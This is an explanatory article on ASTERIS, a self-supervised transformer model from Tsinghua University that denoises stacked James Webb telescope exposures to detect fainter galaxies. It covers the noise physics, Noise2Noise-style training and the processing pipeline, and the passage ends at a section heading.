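# ASTERIS: Tsinghua University's AI model for finding fainter objects in telescope images

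## What ASTERIS is and why faint objects are hard to detect

ASTERIS is a neural network that combines several telescope exposures of the same patch of sky into one image with less noise. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing built it and published it in *Science* in February 2026. They developed it mainly for the James Webb Space Telescope, an infrared observatory with a 6.5-metre mirror, and also tried it on images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii. In tests with artificial sources, it detected objects about 2.5 times fainter than the standard way of combining exposures could. The team applied it to one of Webb's deepest fields and listed 162 candidate galaxies from the first several hundred million years of the universe, roughly three times as many as earlier searches of that field found.

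### The team, the paper and the name

*Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its tests. *Science* received the manuscript on 12 May 2025, accepted it on 28 January 2026 and put it online on 19 February. Tsinghua University's announcement, *AI-Powered "ASTERIS" Model Pushes the Frontiers of Deep-Universe Exploration* (2026), gives 20 February, probably because of the time difference.

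Two groups did most of the work. Deng (2026), in *最暗弱深空星系图绘制成功*, a *Guangming Daily* report, names them as Qionghai Dai's Imaging and Intelligent Technology Laboratory, in Tsinghua's Department of Automation, and Zheng Cai's group in the Department of Astronomy. The paper has thirteen authors. Yuduo Guo and Hao Zhang, postdoctoral researchers in Automation, and Mingyu Li, a doctoral student in Astronomy, share first authorship. Three of the four people credited with methodology work in Automation, while astronomers did most of the Webb data preparation.

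ASTERIS has two official expansions. Guo and colleagues call the algorithm Astronomical Self-supervised Transformer-based Denoising, while in its press release Tsinghua University calls it Astronomical Spatiotemporal Enhancement and Reconstruction for Image Synthesis. The paper's version is the better description, though the other fits the letters more closely. "Self-supervised" means that the network learned from noisy exposures alone, with no clean images to copy. A transformer is a type of network that can relate distant parts of its input to each other. "Image synthesis" usually means generating pictures, which is not the purpose here. The model's Chinese name is 星衍 (Xingyan).

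ASTERIS turns eight exposures from the same instrument into one image of the field. The exposures are first aligned so that a given star falls on the same pixel in all of them. ASTERIS runs after the standard calibration that turns raw detector readings into images, and before the software that searches an image for sources. Astronomers normally average the exposures at that stage. The network processes only the faint parts of the field. Pixels well above the noise bypass it and rejoin the image at the end.

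### Magnitudes, blur and exposures

Astronomers give brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which a larger number means a fainter object. Two sources with fluxes f₁ and f₂ differ by

m₁ − m₂ = −2.5 log₁₀(f₁/f₂),

so five magnitudes are a factor of 100 in flux, and one magnitude is the fifth root of 100, or 2.512. On the AB system, the version of the scale that the ASTERIS team uses, a source of 31.4 magnitudes has a flux of one nanojansky (10⁻³⁵ watts per square metre per hertz). A source of 31 magnitudes delivers about 1.4 nanojanskys and one of 32 magnitudes about 0.58.

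The Webb images come from NIRCam, the telescope's near-infrared camera. *NIRCam Performance on JWST In Flight* (Rieke, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two copies of one camera side by side, which together cover 9.7 square arcminutes of sky. Inside each copy, a beam splitter sends light of 0.6 to 2.3 micrometres to one set of detectors and light of 2.4 to 5 micrometres to another, so the camera observes through two filters at once. Filters are named for their wavelength, so F115W is a wide filter centred near 1.15 micrometres.

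Infrared observations matter for studying early galaxies because the expansion of the universe stretches their light, an effect called redshift. Light from a galaxy at redshift z arrives with its wavelength multiplied by 1 + z, and a higher z means the light left the galaxy earlier. Ultraviolet light emitted at 0.12 micrometres by a galaxy at redshift 9 reaches Webb as infrared light at 1.2 micrometres.

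In every telescope, diffraction and optical imperfections spread a star's light into a small blurred shape called the point spread function (PSF). In the Webb images that Guo and colleagues use, about 80% of a point source's light falls inside a circle with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds. That circle covers about 38 of their 0.04-arcsecond pixels, and each pixel adds its own noise to the measurement.

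The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is the measured flux divided by its random uncertainty, σ. A common standard for a detection is 5σ, which is strict because images contain so many pixels. The team quotes processing times for images of 1,650 by 1,650 pixels, or 2.7 million in total. If the noise follows a bell curve and each pixel is independent, about 3,700 pixels in such an image will rise above 3σ by chance, and on average fewer than one will rise above 5σ.

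Deep surveys split their observing time into many exposures and shift the telescope slightly between them, a practice called dithering. Each source lands on different detector pixels each time, which limits the effect of faulty pixels and of cosmic rays, charged particles that leave false bright spots. Astronomers then align the exposures, discard values that lie far from the rest, and average the remaining values pixel by pixel. This method is called co-addition, or stacking, and ASTERIS is an alternative to it.

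### Where the noise comes from

Some noise comes from the light itself, because photons arrive at random. If a detector should record N photons on average, the actual count will typically be off by about √N. Photons from the sky add this noise too, and for faint objects they make up nearly all the light recorded. *How Dark the Sky* (Rigby, Lightsey and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the Hubble Space Telescope. In Hubble's deepest image at 1.6 micrometres, after 323,000 seconds, a magnitude-29.1 source had produced about 9,000 counts and the background a million. The square root of a million is 1,000, so the S/N could not exceed 9. Before launch, engineers expected NIRCam to reach the same S/N in 9,500 seconds, with 1,600 counts from the source and 20,000 from the background.

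A standard formula puts the pieces together. Let S be the rate of counts from the object, B the rate of background counts per pixel, n the number of pixels in the measuring circle, R the read noise per pixel (the random error that the electronics add when they read the detector) and t the exposure time. Then

S/N = S·t / √(S·t + n·B·t + n·R²).

For a faint object in a long exposure, the middle term under the root is much larger than the other two, so the formula simplifies to S·√t / √(n·B). Astronomers call such observations background-limited. The time needed to reach a given S/N is then proportional to the background, as Rigby and colleagues note, and inversely proportional to the square of the object's brightness.

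*JWST's PEARLS* (2022), an overview of a Webb survey, treats the sky's background brightness between detected objects as the sum of zodiacal light, diffuse light from the Milky Way, stray light, heat from the telescope and instruments, and any light from galaxies too faint for the catalogue. The detector adds its own errors. The table shows to what extent better hardware can help with each source.

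| Source of noise | How it arises | What better hardware can do |
|---|---|---|
| Photon statistics | Photons arrive at random | A larger mirror collects more of them, which lowers the relative error |
| Zodiacal light | Dust in the solar system reflects sunlight and glows at longer wavelengths | Cannot remove it; sharper images let less of it into each measurement |
| Galactic light | Dust in the Milky Way glows | Cannot remove it; sharper images help in the same way |
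| Stray light | Light from outside the field scatters off mirror dust and telescope structures | Cleaner mirrors and better shielding reduce it |
| The telescope's own heat | Mirrors and sunshield radiate in the infrared | Cooling reduces it |
| Read noise | Electronics add a random error when they read a pixel | Better detectors reduce it |
| 1/f noise | The readout electronics drift slowly during a read | Better readout schemes reduce it |

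Ground-based telescopes also pick up light that the atmosphere scatters. Guo and colleagues make much the same distinction as the table, saying that larger mirrors and better instruments collect more photons and cut read noise but cannot correct for zodiacal, Galactic or atmospheric light. Observers can reduce zodiacal and Galactic light, but not eliminate it, by pointing away from the plane of the solar system and the plane of the Milky Way.

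At NIRCam's wavelengths, 0.6 to 5 micrometres, the main obstacle to detecting faint objects is light from the sky. Rigby and colleagues measured Webb's background after launch and found that natural sky light limits almost all observations below 12.5 micrometres. Heat from the mirrors, which are at 35 to 55 kelvin, matters most beyond about 20 micrometres. Tsinghua University's press release lists the telescope's heat alongside zodiacal and Galactic light as part of a "fog" over faint objects, but heat contributes little to the background in NIRCam images. Stray light contributes more, though removing all of it would bring only a small gain. According to the same measurements, exposures would be at most 30 to 40% shorter than the pre-launch forecast, equivalent to less than 0.3 magnitudes of extra depth in the same exposure time.

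Read noise is also small. Rieke and colleagues report that it averages 6.4 electrons for the short-wavelength detectors and 7.5 for the long-wavelength ones in 1,000 seconds, and they find that NIRCam is background-limited through its wide filters.

### What averaging buys, and what one magnitude costs

Co-addition works because random errors partly cancel. Suppose M exposures each record the same true brightness s in a pixel, plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of the M exposures has variance Mσ². The average is the sum divided by M, so its variance is Mσ²/M², or σ²/M. The noise in the average is therefore σ/√M, and since the signal is still s, the S/N has grown by a factor of √M.

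Eight exposures give a 2.8-fold gain over a single one, or 1.1 magnitudes. GLIMPSE, a Webb survey that the ASTERIS team used for its tests, took 21 times as many, with 168 exposures of one field in F115W. By the square-root law, those should reach only 1.65 magnitudes deeper than eight would.

Guo and colleagues give an example in the same filter. Moving the 5σ limit from magnitude 31 to 32 means detecting sources 2.512 times fainter. Since S/N grows with the square root of time, the exposure must be 2.512², or about 6.3, times longer. A 4-day observation would therefore take 25 days, which they round to about a month. Going one magnitude deeper at the same rate would take more than five months, for one filter and one small field.

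The absolute exposure times in this example look too long. For F115W, Rieke and colleagues list a sensitivity of 8.57 nanojanskys at 10σ in 10,000 seconds. By the square-root law, reaching magnitude 31 would then take about one day at 5σ and four days at 10σ. The team took its figures from Webb's exposure-time calculator, and a wider measuring circle or a brighter assumed sky could explain the difference. The factor of 6.3 is the same either way.

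A larger mirror could also provide the one-magnitude gain. When only diffraction limits a telescope's sharpness, a wider mirror collects more light from an object and concentrates it into a smaller spot, while the amount of sky light in that spot stays constant. The S/N therefore grows with the square of the diameter. Gaining one magnitude takes a mirror 1.6 times wider, or about 10 metres across in Webb's case. Hua (2026), in *清华发布重要成果!突破天文观测深度极限*, a short report for *Science and Technology Daily*, makes the same comparison, saying that ASTERIS raises the effective aperture from 6.4 to nearly 10 metres. This figure is the one-magnitude gain expressed as a mirror size, not a separate measurement. It applies only to depth, because software does not give an image the finer detail of a 10-metre mirror.

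### How real noise breaks the rule

The square-root law holds only if the errors are independent, and in real exposures they partly depend on each other. The clearest case in Webb's detectors is 1/f noise, named for the way its power rises as frequency falls. *Exoplanet Spectroscopy with JWST NIRISS* (2023) explains how it produces stripes. The electronics read the pixels one at a time, taking 10 microseconds for each, while the noise adds a slowly drifting offset. The offset hardly changes while one line is read, so every pixel in that line receives almost the same false signal, and the next line receives a slightly different one. On NIRCam the stripes run along the rows, and *JWST Noise Floor I* (2020) shows them on a dark frame, an exposure with no light falling on the detector.

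Each detector has reference pixels that do not respond to light and that track part of the drift, but the correction is incomplete. According to *The JWST Early Release Observations* (2022), the stripes did little harm to Webb's first public images of bright nebulae but were obvious in the deep image of the galaxy cluster SMACS J0723. The image processors masked the bright sources and used the median of each row to adjust it, which they considered a first-order fix. Calibration has improved several times since, but Joo, Jee and colleagues (2026), in *Mature but Still Growing*, a study of very diffuse light in a distant galaxy cluster, still rank 1/f noise and "wisps" of scattered light as the dominant systematic errors in NIRCam images.

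Image processing creates further correlations in the noise. Software aligns dithered exposures by resampling them onto a common grid. Each new pixel mixes values from several old ones, so neighbouring pixels share part of their noise.

Errors can be correlated between pixels within one exposure or between exposures, and the two kinds have different effects. Stripes from 1/f noise are correlated within an exposure. The drift starts afresh with every read, so the stripes differ from one exposure to the next, and stacking reduces them at the usual rate. But when a few dozen neighbouring pixels are off in the same direction, the total brightness measured in a circle around a source is far noisier than the scatter of single pixels suggests, and a cluster of such pixels can look like a faint galaxy.

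Errors that repeat from one exposure to the next damage the law itself. If any two exposures have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

(σ²/M)·[1 + (M − 1)·ρ].

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the earlier result. For any positive ρ, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many exposures are stacked. If ρ were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, stacking 8 exposures would improve the S/N by a factor of 2.4 instead of 2.8, and stacking 168 would improve it by a factor of 4.2 instead of 13. Structured sky light is correlated between exposures in this way. Rigby and colleagues describe the Galactic part of the background as constant in time and uneven across the detector's field. It therefore adds the same false bumps in the same place in every exposure, and stacking can't remove them. Wisps also recur, but at fixed places on the detector, so dithering moves them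 relative to the sky and spreads them out.

Guo and colleagues name three causes of correlation: structured background emission, instrumental effects and the PSF. The PSF blurs a source's light over neighbouring pixels, but the photons still land independently, so the random variations in the pixels' photon counts are uncorrelated. The blurring gives every real point source the same shape, while a chance fluctuation can take any shape, even a single bright pixel.

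### The argument for a deeper limit

From these facts the team draws the case for ASTERIS. It has four steps:

1. Part of the noise in real exposures follows patterns, across neighbouring pixels and across exposures.
2. A network that sees enough examples can learn such patterns and correct for them.
3. Co-addition treats every pixel separately and so makes no use of them.
4. The same exposures therefore hold enough information for a deeper detection limit than co-addition reaches.

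The paper concludes cautiously that co-addition improves the S/N, "but a deeper detection limit might theoretically be achievable". The university's publicity is less careful and gets the starting assumption wrong. Tsinghua University's *Science 2026* (2026), a news item on a Department of Automation website, says traditional stacking assumes that noise is "uniform or correlated". The standard assumption is actually that noise is independent from pixel to pixel, and the paper's argument depends on that assumption being wrong.

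People who work with Webb's images have documented since before launch that its noise is partly correlated. The claim about co-addition follows from how co-addition works. The row-by-row correction of Webb's first deep image already exploited one noise pattern, that a stripe shifts a whole row at once. A person had to notice the stripes and write that rule, whereas a network might find patterns that nobody has described.

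It is much less clear how much patterned noise is left for the network to find. The ASTERIS team subtracts 1/f stripes in the ordinary way before the exposures reach the network, which largely removes the most obvious pattern. Most of the noise in a wide NIRCam filter is the photon noise of the sky, which has no pattern to learn. The argument shows that some improvement over stacking is possible, but only tests can establish whether it is as large as a magnitude.

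The four steps also leave out a second way a network can outperform averaging. It can learn what faint sources usually look like, starting with the fixed shape of the PSF, and favour fluctuations that resemble them. Guo and colleagues report that in a test on real Webb images, ASTERIS drew on "statistical priors previously learned from the training datasets" as well as the eight exposures it was given. Such priors can help reveal a real galaxy hidden in the noise, but they can also make a chance fluctuation look more like a galaxy.

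## How a network learns to remove noise without clean images

### Why astronomy has so few clean images

Engineers usually train a denoising network on pairs of images of the same scene, one noisy and one clean. The network estimates the clean image from the noisy one. A formula called the loss function measures the estimate's error, and the training program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce that error. This method, called supervised training, suits photography, where a tripod and a long exposure give a nearly clean image.

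Every image of the sky contains photon noise, so astronomers have had to use substitutes for clean images. Some draw artificial galaxies and add artificial noise. Others pair a short exposure with a long exposure or deep stack of the same field. Guo and colleagues object that simulated images differ substantially from real ones, whose noise is complex and variable, and that long exposures use up scarce telescope time. *AstroSURE* (Vaheb, Fabbro and Draper, 2026), a comparison of denoising methods, adds that stacking can introduce artefacts and that networks trained on stacks often work poorly with other instruments. A team looking for objects too faint to appear in the deepest existing stack also has no deeper stack to use as the clean example.

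### Predicting one noisy image from another

Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Noise2Noise* that a network can learn to remove noise without clean images. They gave the network one noisy image and trained it to predict a second noisy image of the same scene. The network cannot predict the random errors in the second image from the first, so the best it can do is predict what the two images have in common.

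The proof takes a few lines. Let s be the true brightness of a pixel. The input image records x = s + e and the target image records y = s + e′, where e and e′ are random errors. The network's output for the pixel is f(x), although in practice it also uses the surrounding pixels. Its squared error against the noisy target is

(f(x) − y)² = (f(x) − s)² − 2·(f(x) − s)·e′ + e′².

Now average over many examples. The factor f(x) − s depends only on the true scene and the noise in the input. If e′ averages zero whatever those are, the middle term averages zero too. That leaves

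average of (f(x) − y)² = average of (f(x) − s)² + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the target. No choice of weights can change σ², so the weights that best predict the noisy target are also the ones that best predict the clean image.

In an invented example, a pixel has a true brightness of 10 units. Five possible target exposures read 7, 9, 10, 10 and 14, which average 10. The network receives only the input, so it must give the same output for all five.

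| Network's answer | Average squared error against the five readings | Squared error against the true value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.2 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 11 | 6.2 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 9.2 | 4 | 5.2 |

The noisy readings make every answer look worse by 5.2, their variance, and leave 10 as the best one.

In real training, the network is rarely given five targets for one input. Instead, it averages across a huge number of similar patches. Lehtinen and colleagues calculate that, for uncorrelated noise, the extra error from noisy targets is the noise variance divided by the number of target pixels, so it shrinks as the training set grows. *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025) reports that, in practice, finite data slightly reduces performance. The original experiments, on everyday photographs with artificial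 noise, showed almost no drop. Networks trained on clean targets scored 31.63 decibels with bell-curve noise and 30.59 with photon noise (higher is better), compared with 31.61 and 30.57 for networks trained on noisy targets.

Lehtinen and colleagues also found that averaging noisy exposures into a clean target is a poor use of them, which is relevant to how telescope time is used. They compared three ways to use 2,000 noisy exposures. Taking 20 exposures of each of 100 scenes and averaging 19 of the 20 into a clean target gave the worst results. Using the same exposures as noisy pairs was better by several tenths of a decibel, and photographing 1,000 scenes twice each was better again by a similar amount.

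Even with perfect clean targets, the network's output would not be exact. Many different scenes could have produced a given noisy input, and the output that minimizes squared error is their average, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. If 30% of the training patches with a certain faint smudge contained a galaxy of a given brightness and the rest contained only noise, the best output would be a smudge with 30% of that brightness. The priors that Guo and colleagues mention enter the image through this averaging, which also tends to make such networks blur detail whose position is uncertain.

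### What the proof requires

The proof assumes that the target's errors average zero and cannot be predicted from the input. The noise does not have to follow a bell curve or have a known level, and it can be stronger where the source is brighter, as photon noise is.

The errors in neighbouring pixels do not have to be independent either. Lehtinen and colleagues tested this by blurring artificial noise into patches. Training became slower, but the final quality changed by no more than 0.1 decibels. Noise2Noise can therefore remove any 1/f striping that remains after calibration, because the stripes differ from one exposure to the next.

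This training cannot remove an error that repeats. If the same false bump appears in both images, the network can predict it, and training rewards that prediction. This narrows the argument for ASTERIS, in which structured background emission is one of the patterns to exploit. A network trained this way cannot distinguish uneven Galactic light from a real source. It can learn to remove patterns that link neighbouring pixels within an exposure, but not patterns that stay fixed on the sky.

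The noise must average zero, which also limits how a team may prepare its data. Readings of 5 and 15 average 10, but converting them to magnitudes before averaging gives the equivalent of a flux of only 8.7. Lehtinen and colleagues had the same problem with computer-generated scenes, which came out too dark when they compressed the brightness scale of the targets. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another, as the ASTERIS team does, avoids this problem.

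ASTERIS sets aside pixels more than 3σ above the background before training, and cutting off high values introduces a bias. If a pixel's true brightness is 2σ and the noise follows a bell curve, about 16% of its readings exceed 3σ. If the program simply dropped them, the rest would average 0.29σ too low. For a pixel of empty sky, the same cut shifts the average by less than 0.005σ, so the bias is a concern only for pixels near the threshold. Guo and colleagues found no systematic brightness error in their tests with artificial sources.

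### Means, medians and outliers

The mean of the readings is the answer z that minimizes the total squared error. As z changes, the slope of that error is twice the sum of the differences between z and each reading. The slope is zero at the mean, where the positive and negative differences cancel.

With absolute error, only the number of readings on each side of z matters. Raising z slightly increases its distance from every reading below and reduces its distance from every reading above by the same amount. The total error therefore falls as long as more readings lie above z than below, and it is smallest at the median.

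The difference matters when a reading is badly wrong. If a cosmic ray turns the 14 in the example into 114, the mean rises from 10 to 30, while the median stays at 10. Lehtinen and colleagues demonstrated this by printing random text over photographs. Networks trained with squared error shifted the pictures towards the average colour of the text, while networks trained with absolute error recovered the original colours. The median fails once more than half of the readings are corrupted, so Lehtinen and colleagues used a third loss for those cases, which trains the network to predict the most common value.

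The median also has a drawback for very faint light. A pixel that receives half a photon on average records none about 61% of the time, so its median is zero and the source disappears. The distribution of counts becomes less skewed as the counts rise. In Webb's wide filters, each pixel receives many photons from the sky during a long exposure, so the mean and median nearly agree.

### Learning from a single image

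Noise2Noise needs at least two exposures of an unchanging scene. In *Noise2Void*, Krull, Buchholz and Jug (2018) removed that requirement for microscope images. Their network predicts each pixel from its neighbours without seeing the pixel itself. Without this blind spot, it would copy the noisy value. In practice, they pick random pixels in a 64 by 64 pixel patch, overwrite each with a value from nearby, and calculate the loss only at those positions. The network can use the surrounding pixels to estimate the true brightness, because real structures extend over several pixels, but not to predict the hidden pixel's error, provided that errors are independent from pixel to pixel.

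Other methods find different ways to get a training target out of one image.

| Method | Training material | Task | What must be true of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise2Noise | Two or more images of each scene | Predict one image from another | Independent between the images |
| Noise2Void | Single images | Predict a hidden pixel from its neighbours | Independent between pixels |
| Self2Self | One image | Fill in randomly hidden pixels many times and average the results | Independent between pixels |
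| Neighbor2Neighbor | Single images | Split an image into two smaller ones made of adjacent pixels and predict one from the other | Independent between adjacent pixels, which must also have nearly the same true brightness |

Noise2Void relies on the noise in each pixel being independent of the noise in its neighbours. *Speckle2Self* (2025) explains that this makes it unsuited to ultrasound, where each speckle covers many pixels. Webb images have a milder form of the same problem, since resampling makes neighbouring pixels share noise. A blind-spot network could therefore predict part of a hidden pixel's error from its neighbours and leave it in the image. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) handles structured noise in single images and comes within half a decibel of Noise2Noise, but it works by adding more noise of the same kind, so the user must know the noise's statistics.

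Stars are also difficult because their light is concentrated in so few pixels. In the F115W filter, the core of Webb's PSF is about 0.036 arcseconds wide at half its peak brightness, slightly less than one pixel in the ASTERIS team's images. Hiding the central pixel of a faint star therefore removes much of the evidence for it. Neighbor2Neighbor has a related weakness, because adjacent pixels across such a star differ greatly in brightness.

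Astronomers had tried both approaches before ASTERIS. *Noise2Astro* (Zhang, Nord and colleagues, 2022) applied Noise2Noise to simulated galaxies. For large, smooth galaxies with their bright centres masked, the network recovered 98.1% of the light with photon noise and 96.5% with bell-curve noise. On a more varied set, the output was biased wherever the light peaked sharply. The team concluded that the network could be accurate to within 5% only for objects that had gentle brightness gradients and resembled the training set. This limit is discouraging for early galaxies, most of which look compact.

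Liu, Quan and colleagues published a single-image method, DenoisingTDR, in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025. A post about the work, *Astronomical Image Denoising by Self-Supervised Deep Learning and Restoration Processes*, describes training a network on one randomly chosen image, using it on similar images, and then limiting the change in every pixel to the noise level. The method cut the noise in solar magnetic maps from about 8 gauss to 2 and made 10-second Hubble exposures look more like 100-second ones. Vaheb and colleagues warn that training on single images and correcting the output with arbitrary thresholds can limit a network to one background level and discard faint sources. Limiting the change in each pixel gives faint sources little protection, because a galaxy near the detection limit is fainter in each pixel than the noise. A change smaller than the noise can therefore still erase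 a real galaxy or create a false one.

Vaheb and colleagues also object that many fields have only one exposure and that ASTERIS's large network takes a lot of computing power to run. The need for multiple exposures limits where astronomers can use ASTERIS, but matters little for deep surveys, which always take many.

### From living brains to the sky

The same Tsinghua laboratory had earlier used several noisy images at once to denoise films of living brains. Neuroscientists make these films with fluorescent indicators that brighten when neurons fire, a technique called calcium imaging. The films are noisy because short frames collect few photons and stronger illumination harms the tissue. According to Tsinghua University, Qionghai Dai's team published a denoising method for such films in *Nature Methods* in August 2021. Two consecutive frames can serve as independent samples of the same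 activity, according to the code's page, *DeepCAD*. The team split consecutive frames into inputs and targets, and fed the network blocks of many frames so that it could use information across time as well as space.

In *Real-time denoising enables high-sensitivity fluorescence time-lapse imaging beyond the shot-noise limit* (2022), Li, Li and colleagues cut the network from 16.3 million parameters to 1 million, which made it fast enough to run during an experiment. To check its output, they used a microscope that split the light between two detectors, one receiving about ten times as many photons as the other. They then compared the denoised version of the fainter recording with the brighter one.

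The method struggled when the sample changed between frames. *Spatial redundancy transformer for self-supervised fluorescence image denoising* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore took its training pairs from adjacent pixels, much as Neighbor2Neighbor does. It also used a transformer in place of the earlier convolutional network, which works mainly with nearby pixels and tended to smooth away fine detail.

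Guo and colleagues do not cite this microscopy work, but ASTERIS is clearly connected to it. Xinyang Li, the first author of the 2022 and 2023 papers, is an author of the ASTERIS paper, as are Dai and Jiamin Wu. ASTERIS also uses a transformer and takes input that spans space and time. Its loss combines squared and absolute error, as the 2022 method's did.

The training method suits images of the sky better than films of the brain, because distant galaxies do not change between exposures. Repeated exposures of a galaxy are also interchangeable, whereas the frames of a film have an order, and a neuron's brightness in one frame helps predict its brightness in the next. The desired result for the galaxy is one still image.

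If the noise follows a bell curve, has the same statistics in every exposure and is independent between exposures, a standard result in statistics shows that the average contains all the information the exposures hold about a constant scene. A network given eight separate exposures could then do no better than one given only their average, so the time dimension would add nothing. Separate exposures help when the noise doesn't meet these conditions, for example when a weak cosmic ray hits one exposure or the stripes are stronger in some than in others.

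### Where the conditions fail

A network learns to reproduce an error that repeats in both input and target. For example, if a faulty pixel always reads 5 units too high and the telescope does not move between exposures, the fault lands on the same patch of sky every time. Where the true brightness is 10, the targets then average 15, and the network learns to output 15. Moving the telescope between exposures, called dithering, prevents this by putting the fault in a different place in each aligned image. If the telescope always moved by the same step, a network could still learn that a fault in one place means another three pixels to the left. The ASTERIS team made such a rule hard to learn by drawing new random sets of input exposures before every pass through the training data. They also inspected the exposures of the JADES Origins Field, where they later searched for early galaxies, and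 discarded 27 that showed strong scattered light or wave-like artefacts.

Afterglow is harder to tell apart from a real faint star, because it is a faint image of a bright star that an infrared detector can retain into the next exposures. Without dithering, it would appear at the same position in several exposures, fading each time, and the network would learn to keep it at roughly its average brightness. With dithering, the sky moves across the detector while the afterglow stays in place, so the afterglow rarely appears at the same sky position in both the input and the target, and the network learns to suppress it.

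A variable star breaks the assumption that both images show the same scene. When its brightness differs between input and target, the network learns to predict a typical value, which is acceptable in a still image but useless for tracking the changes. The problem is worse for brief events. Suppose a source appears in only one of sixteen exposures and is too faint for the program to clip. If that exposure is in the input, none of the eight target exposures contains the source, so the network learns to remove it. Simply averaging the input exposures would have kept the source at one-eighth of its brightness. *TAG-SPARK*, a study from outside the Tsinghua group, found a similar effect in microscopy, where the 2022 method diluted sharp spikes in neural activity and spread artefacts into other frames.

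Poor alignment produces blur. If the target is shifted randomly relative to the input, the network cannot predict the shift, so it learns to output the average over all the shifts in its training data. For a star whose image is a bell curve of standard deviation w, random shifts of standard deviation d in each direction reduce the peak to w²/(w² + d²) of its height. Shifts half as large as w lower the peak by 20%. Stacking misaligned exposures also blurs them, but a network trained on them can blur well-aligned data too. A constant shift would be worse, since the network would learn to move every source.

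A network trained on independent exposures also needs independent exposures when it is used, because it treats agreement between them as evidence of a real source. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving ASTERIS eight copies of a single exposure. Every chance fluctuation appeared eight times, and the output contained numerous false sources. Using four different exposures twice each also produced many false sources, and the team strongly advises against padding out a short set of exposures with duplicates.

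## How ASTERIS turns a stack of exposures into one image

The processing that comes before ASTERIS is nearly the same as for any deep Webb image.

### Calibrating and aligning the exposures

Guo and colleagues first run Webb's standard calibration software. NIRCam's electronics read each pixel several times during an exposure without emptying it, so the recorded charge climbs steadily as light arrives and jumps when a cosmic ray hits. The software flags any jump larger than 3σ and calculates the pixel's brightness from the slope of the other readings. It then corrects for differences in sensitivity between pixels and converts the result to physical units.

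The team then removes the stripes left by 1/f noise. Each NIRCam detector has four amplifiers, each reading a quarter of the columns. The amplifiers drift differently, so the team subtracts the stripes separately for each one. It also corrects for scattered light in the short-wavelength detectors and estimates the sky background.

To align the exposures, a program finds stars and galaxies in each one, matches them to a published catalogue and adjusts the coordinates. It then resamples every exposure onto a common grid of pixels 0.04 arcseconds wide. NIRCam's pixels are about 0.031 arcseconds wide in the short-wavelength detectors and 0.063 in the long-wavelength ones. Each long-wavelength pixel covers about 2.5 pixels on the new grid, so neighbouring pixels in the resampled long-wavelength images share much of their noise.

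Small alignment errors may reduce the network's advantage. *A Deep Learning-Based Method for Enhancing the Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2026) adapts ASTERIS to star sensors, the cameras that spacecraft use to find their orientation. In its simulated images, stars moved by up to 0.2 pixels between frames. The original ASTERIS located them with an error of 0.42 pixels, little better than the 0.49 pixels from stacking. The error fell to 0.31 pixels when the network could shift its sampling points to follow the star, and to 0.12 pixels when a loss term for sharp detail was also added. The images were only 48 pixels wide and their noise was artificial, so these figures do not apply to Webb.

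Eight aligned exposures make a cube of numbers, with two axes for position on the sky and a third for the exposure. Guo and colleagues call the third axis time, which is why the paper's title includes the word "spatiotemporal".

### Splitting the cube at 3σ

The pipeline then splits the cube by brightness. It calculates σ from the pixel values in all the aligned exposures and moves every value more than 3σ above the background into a "bright part". The remaining values form the faint part, which is the only part the network processes.

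This σ describes the scatter in single exposures, so the threshold is higher relative to the noise in the stack. Averaging eight exposures divides independent noise by 2.8, so a pixel at 3σ in each exposure would be at 8.5σ in the stack. The network therefore also processes many pixels that are already obvious after ordinary co-addition.

Before the faint part enters the network, the pipeline normalises it with

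Z = (X − μ)/σ,

where X is a pixel value and μ is the median. A value at the background level becomes 0 and a value one standard deviation above it becomes 1. Exposures through different filters, or of different lengths, then have roughly the same range, so one network can learn from all of them. The pipeline reverses this step after denoising.

The split is the closest match in the paper to the "photometric adaptive screening mechanism" in Tsinghua University's press release. Deng quotes the team as calling this mechanism the core of the model and saying that it directs the model towards faint signals. That description fits the 3σ split well. The release says the mechanism identifies noise fluctuations and distinguishes them from real signals. This does not fit the split, which sorts values only by brightness; any separation of noise from faint sources happens later, in the network. The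 threshold is "adaptive" only in that the pipeline measures σ from the data.

### Two pixels from start to finish

In an invented example of the two routes, the background is 20 units and σ is 10, so the threshold is 50. One pixel is in a very faint galaxy and has a true brightness of 25. The other is in a bright star and has a true brightness of 520. In the last exposure, this second pixel still contains the trace of a cosmic ray.

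| Step | Faint pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Eight readings | 31, 12, 28, 40, 19, 22, 35, 17 | 512, 531, 498, 525, 518, 534, 507, 900 |
| Split at 50 | All below, so they go to the network | All above, so they bypass it |
| Normalised values | 1.1, −0.8, 0.8, 2.0, −0.1, 0.2, 1.5, −0.3 | None |
| Combination | The network's estimate, say 0.45 | The median, 521.5 |
| Value in the final image | 24.5 | 521.5 |
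| Value from ordinary co-addition | 25.5 | 517.9, after rejecting the 900 |

Co-addition gives the faint pixel a value 5.5 units above the background. The noise in an average of eight readings is 3.5 units, so the pixel is only 1.6σ above the background and could easily be a fluctuation. The network uses the same eight readings plus those of the surrounding pixels. Its estimate will stay near the true value of 0.5 if the neighbours are also slightly raised, in the shape of the point spread function, and will be closer to 0 otherwise.

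The network can neither improve nor distort the bright pixel. The median protects it from the cosmic ray. With eight readings and normally distributed noise, a median is about 16% noisier than a mean, which hardly matters for a pixel this bright.

Some pixels have readings on both sides of the 3σ threshold, so their data is split between the two routes. In a patch of empty sky, a cosmic ray may push one reading out of eight over the threshold. Taking the median of the bright part removes it if the pipeline counts the other seven values there as zeros. A pixel whose true brightness is exactly 3σ has about half its readings on each side. The network receives only the lower ones, which are on average 0.8σ too low, and recombination has to make up the difference. Guo and colleagues do not give the exact rule for such mixed pixels, but they plotted brightness along lines that cross from faint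 to bright regions in a real Webb image and found no jump at the boundary.

A single source can also be split between the median and the network. In the tests with artificial stars, those of about magnitude 30 or brighter had some pixels above the threshold, so the final image took their centres from the median and their edges from the network.

### Training pairs

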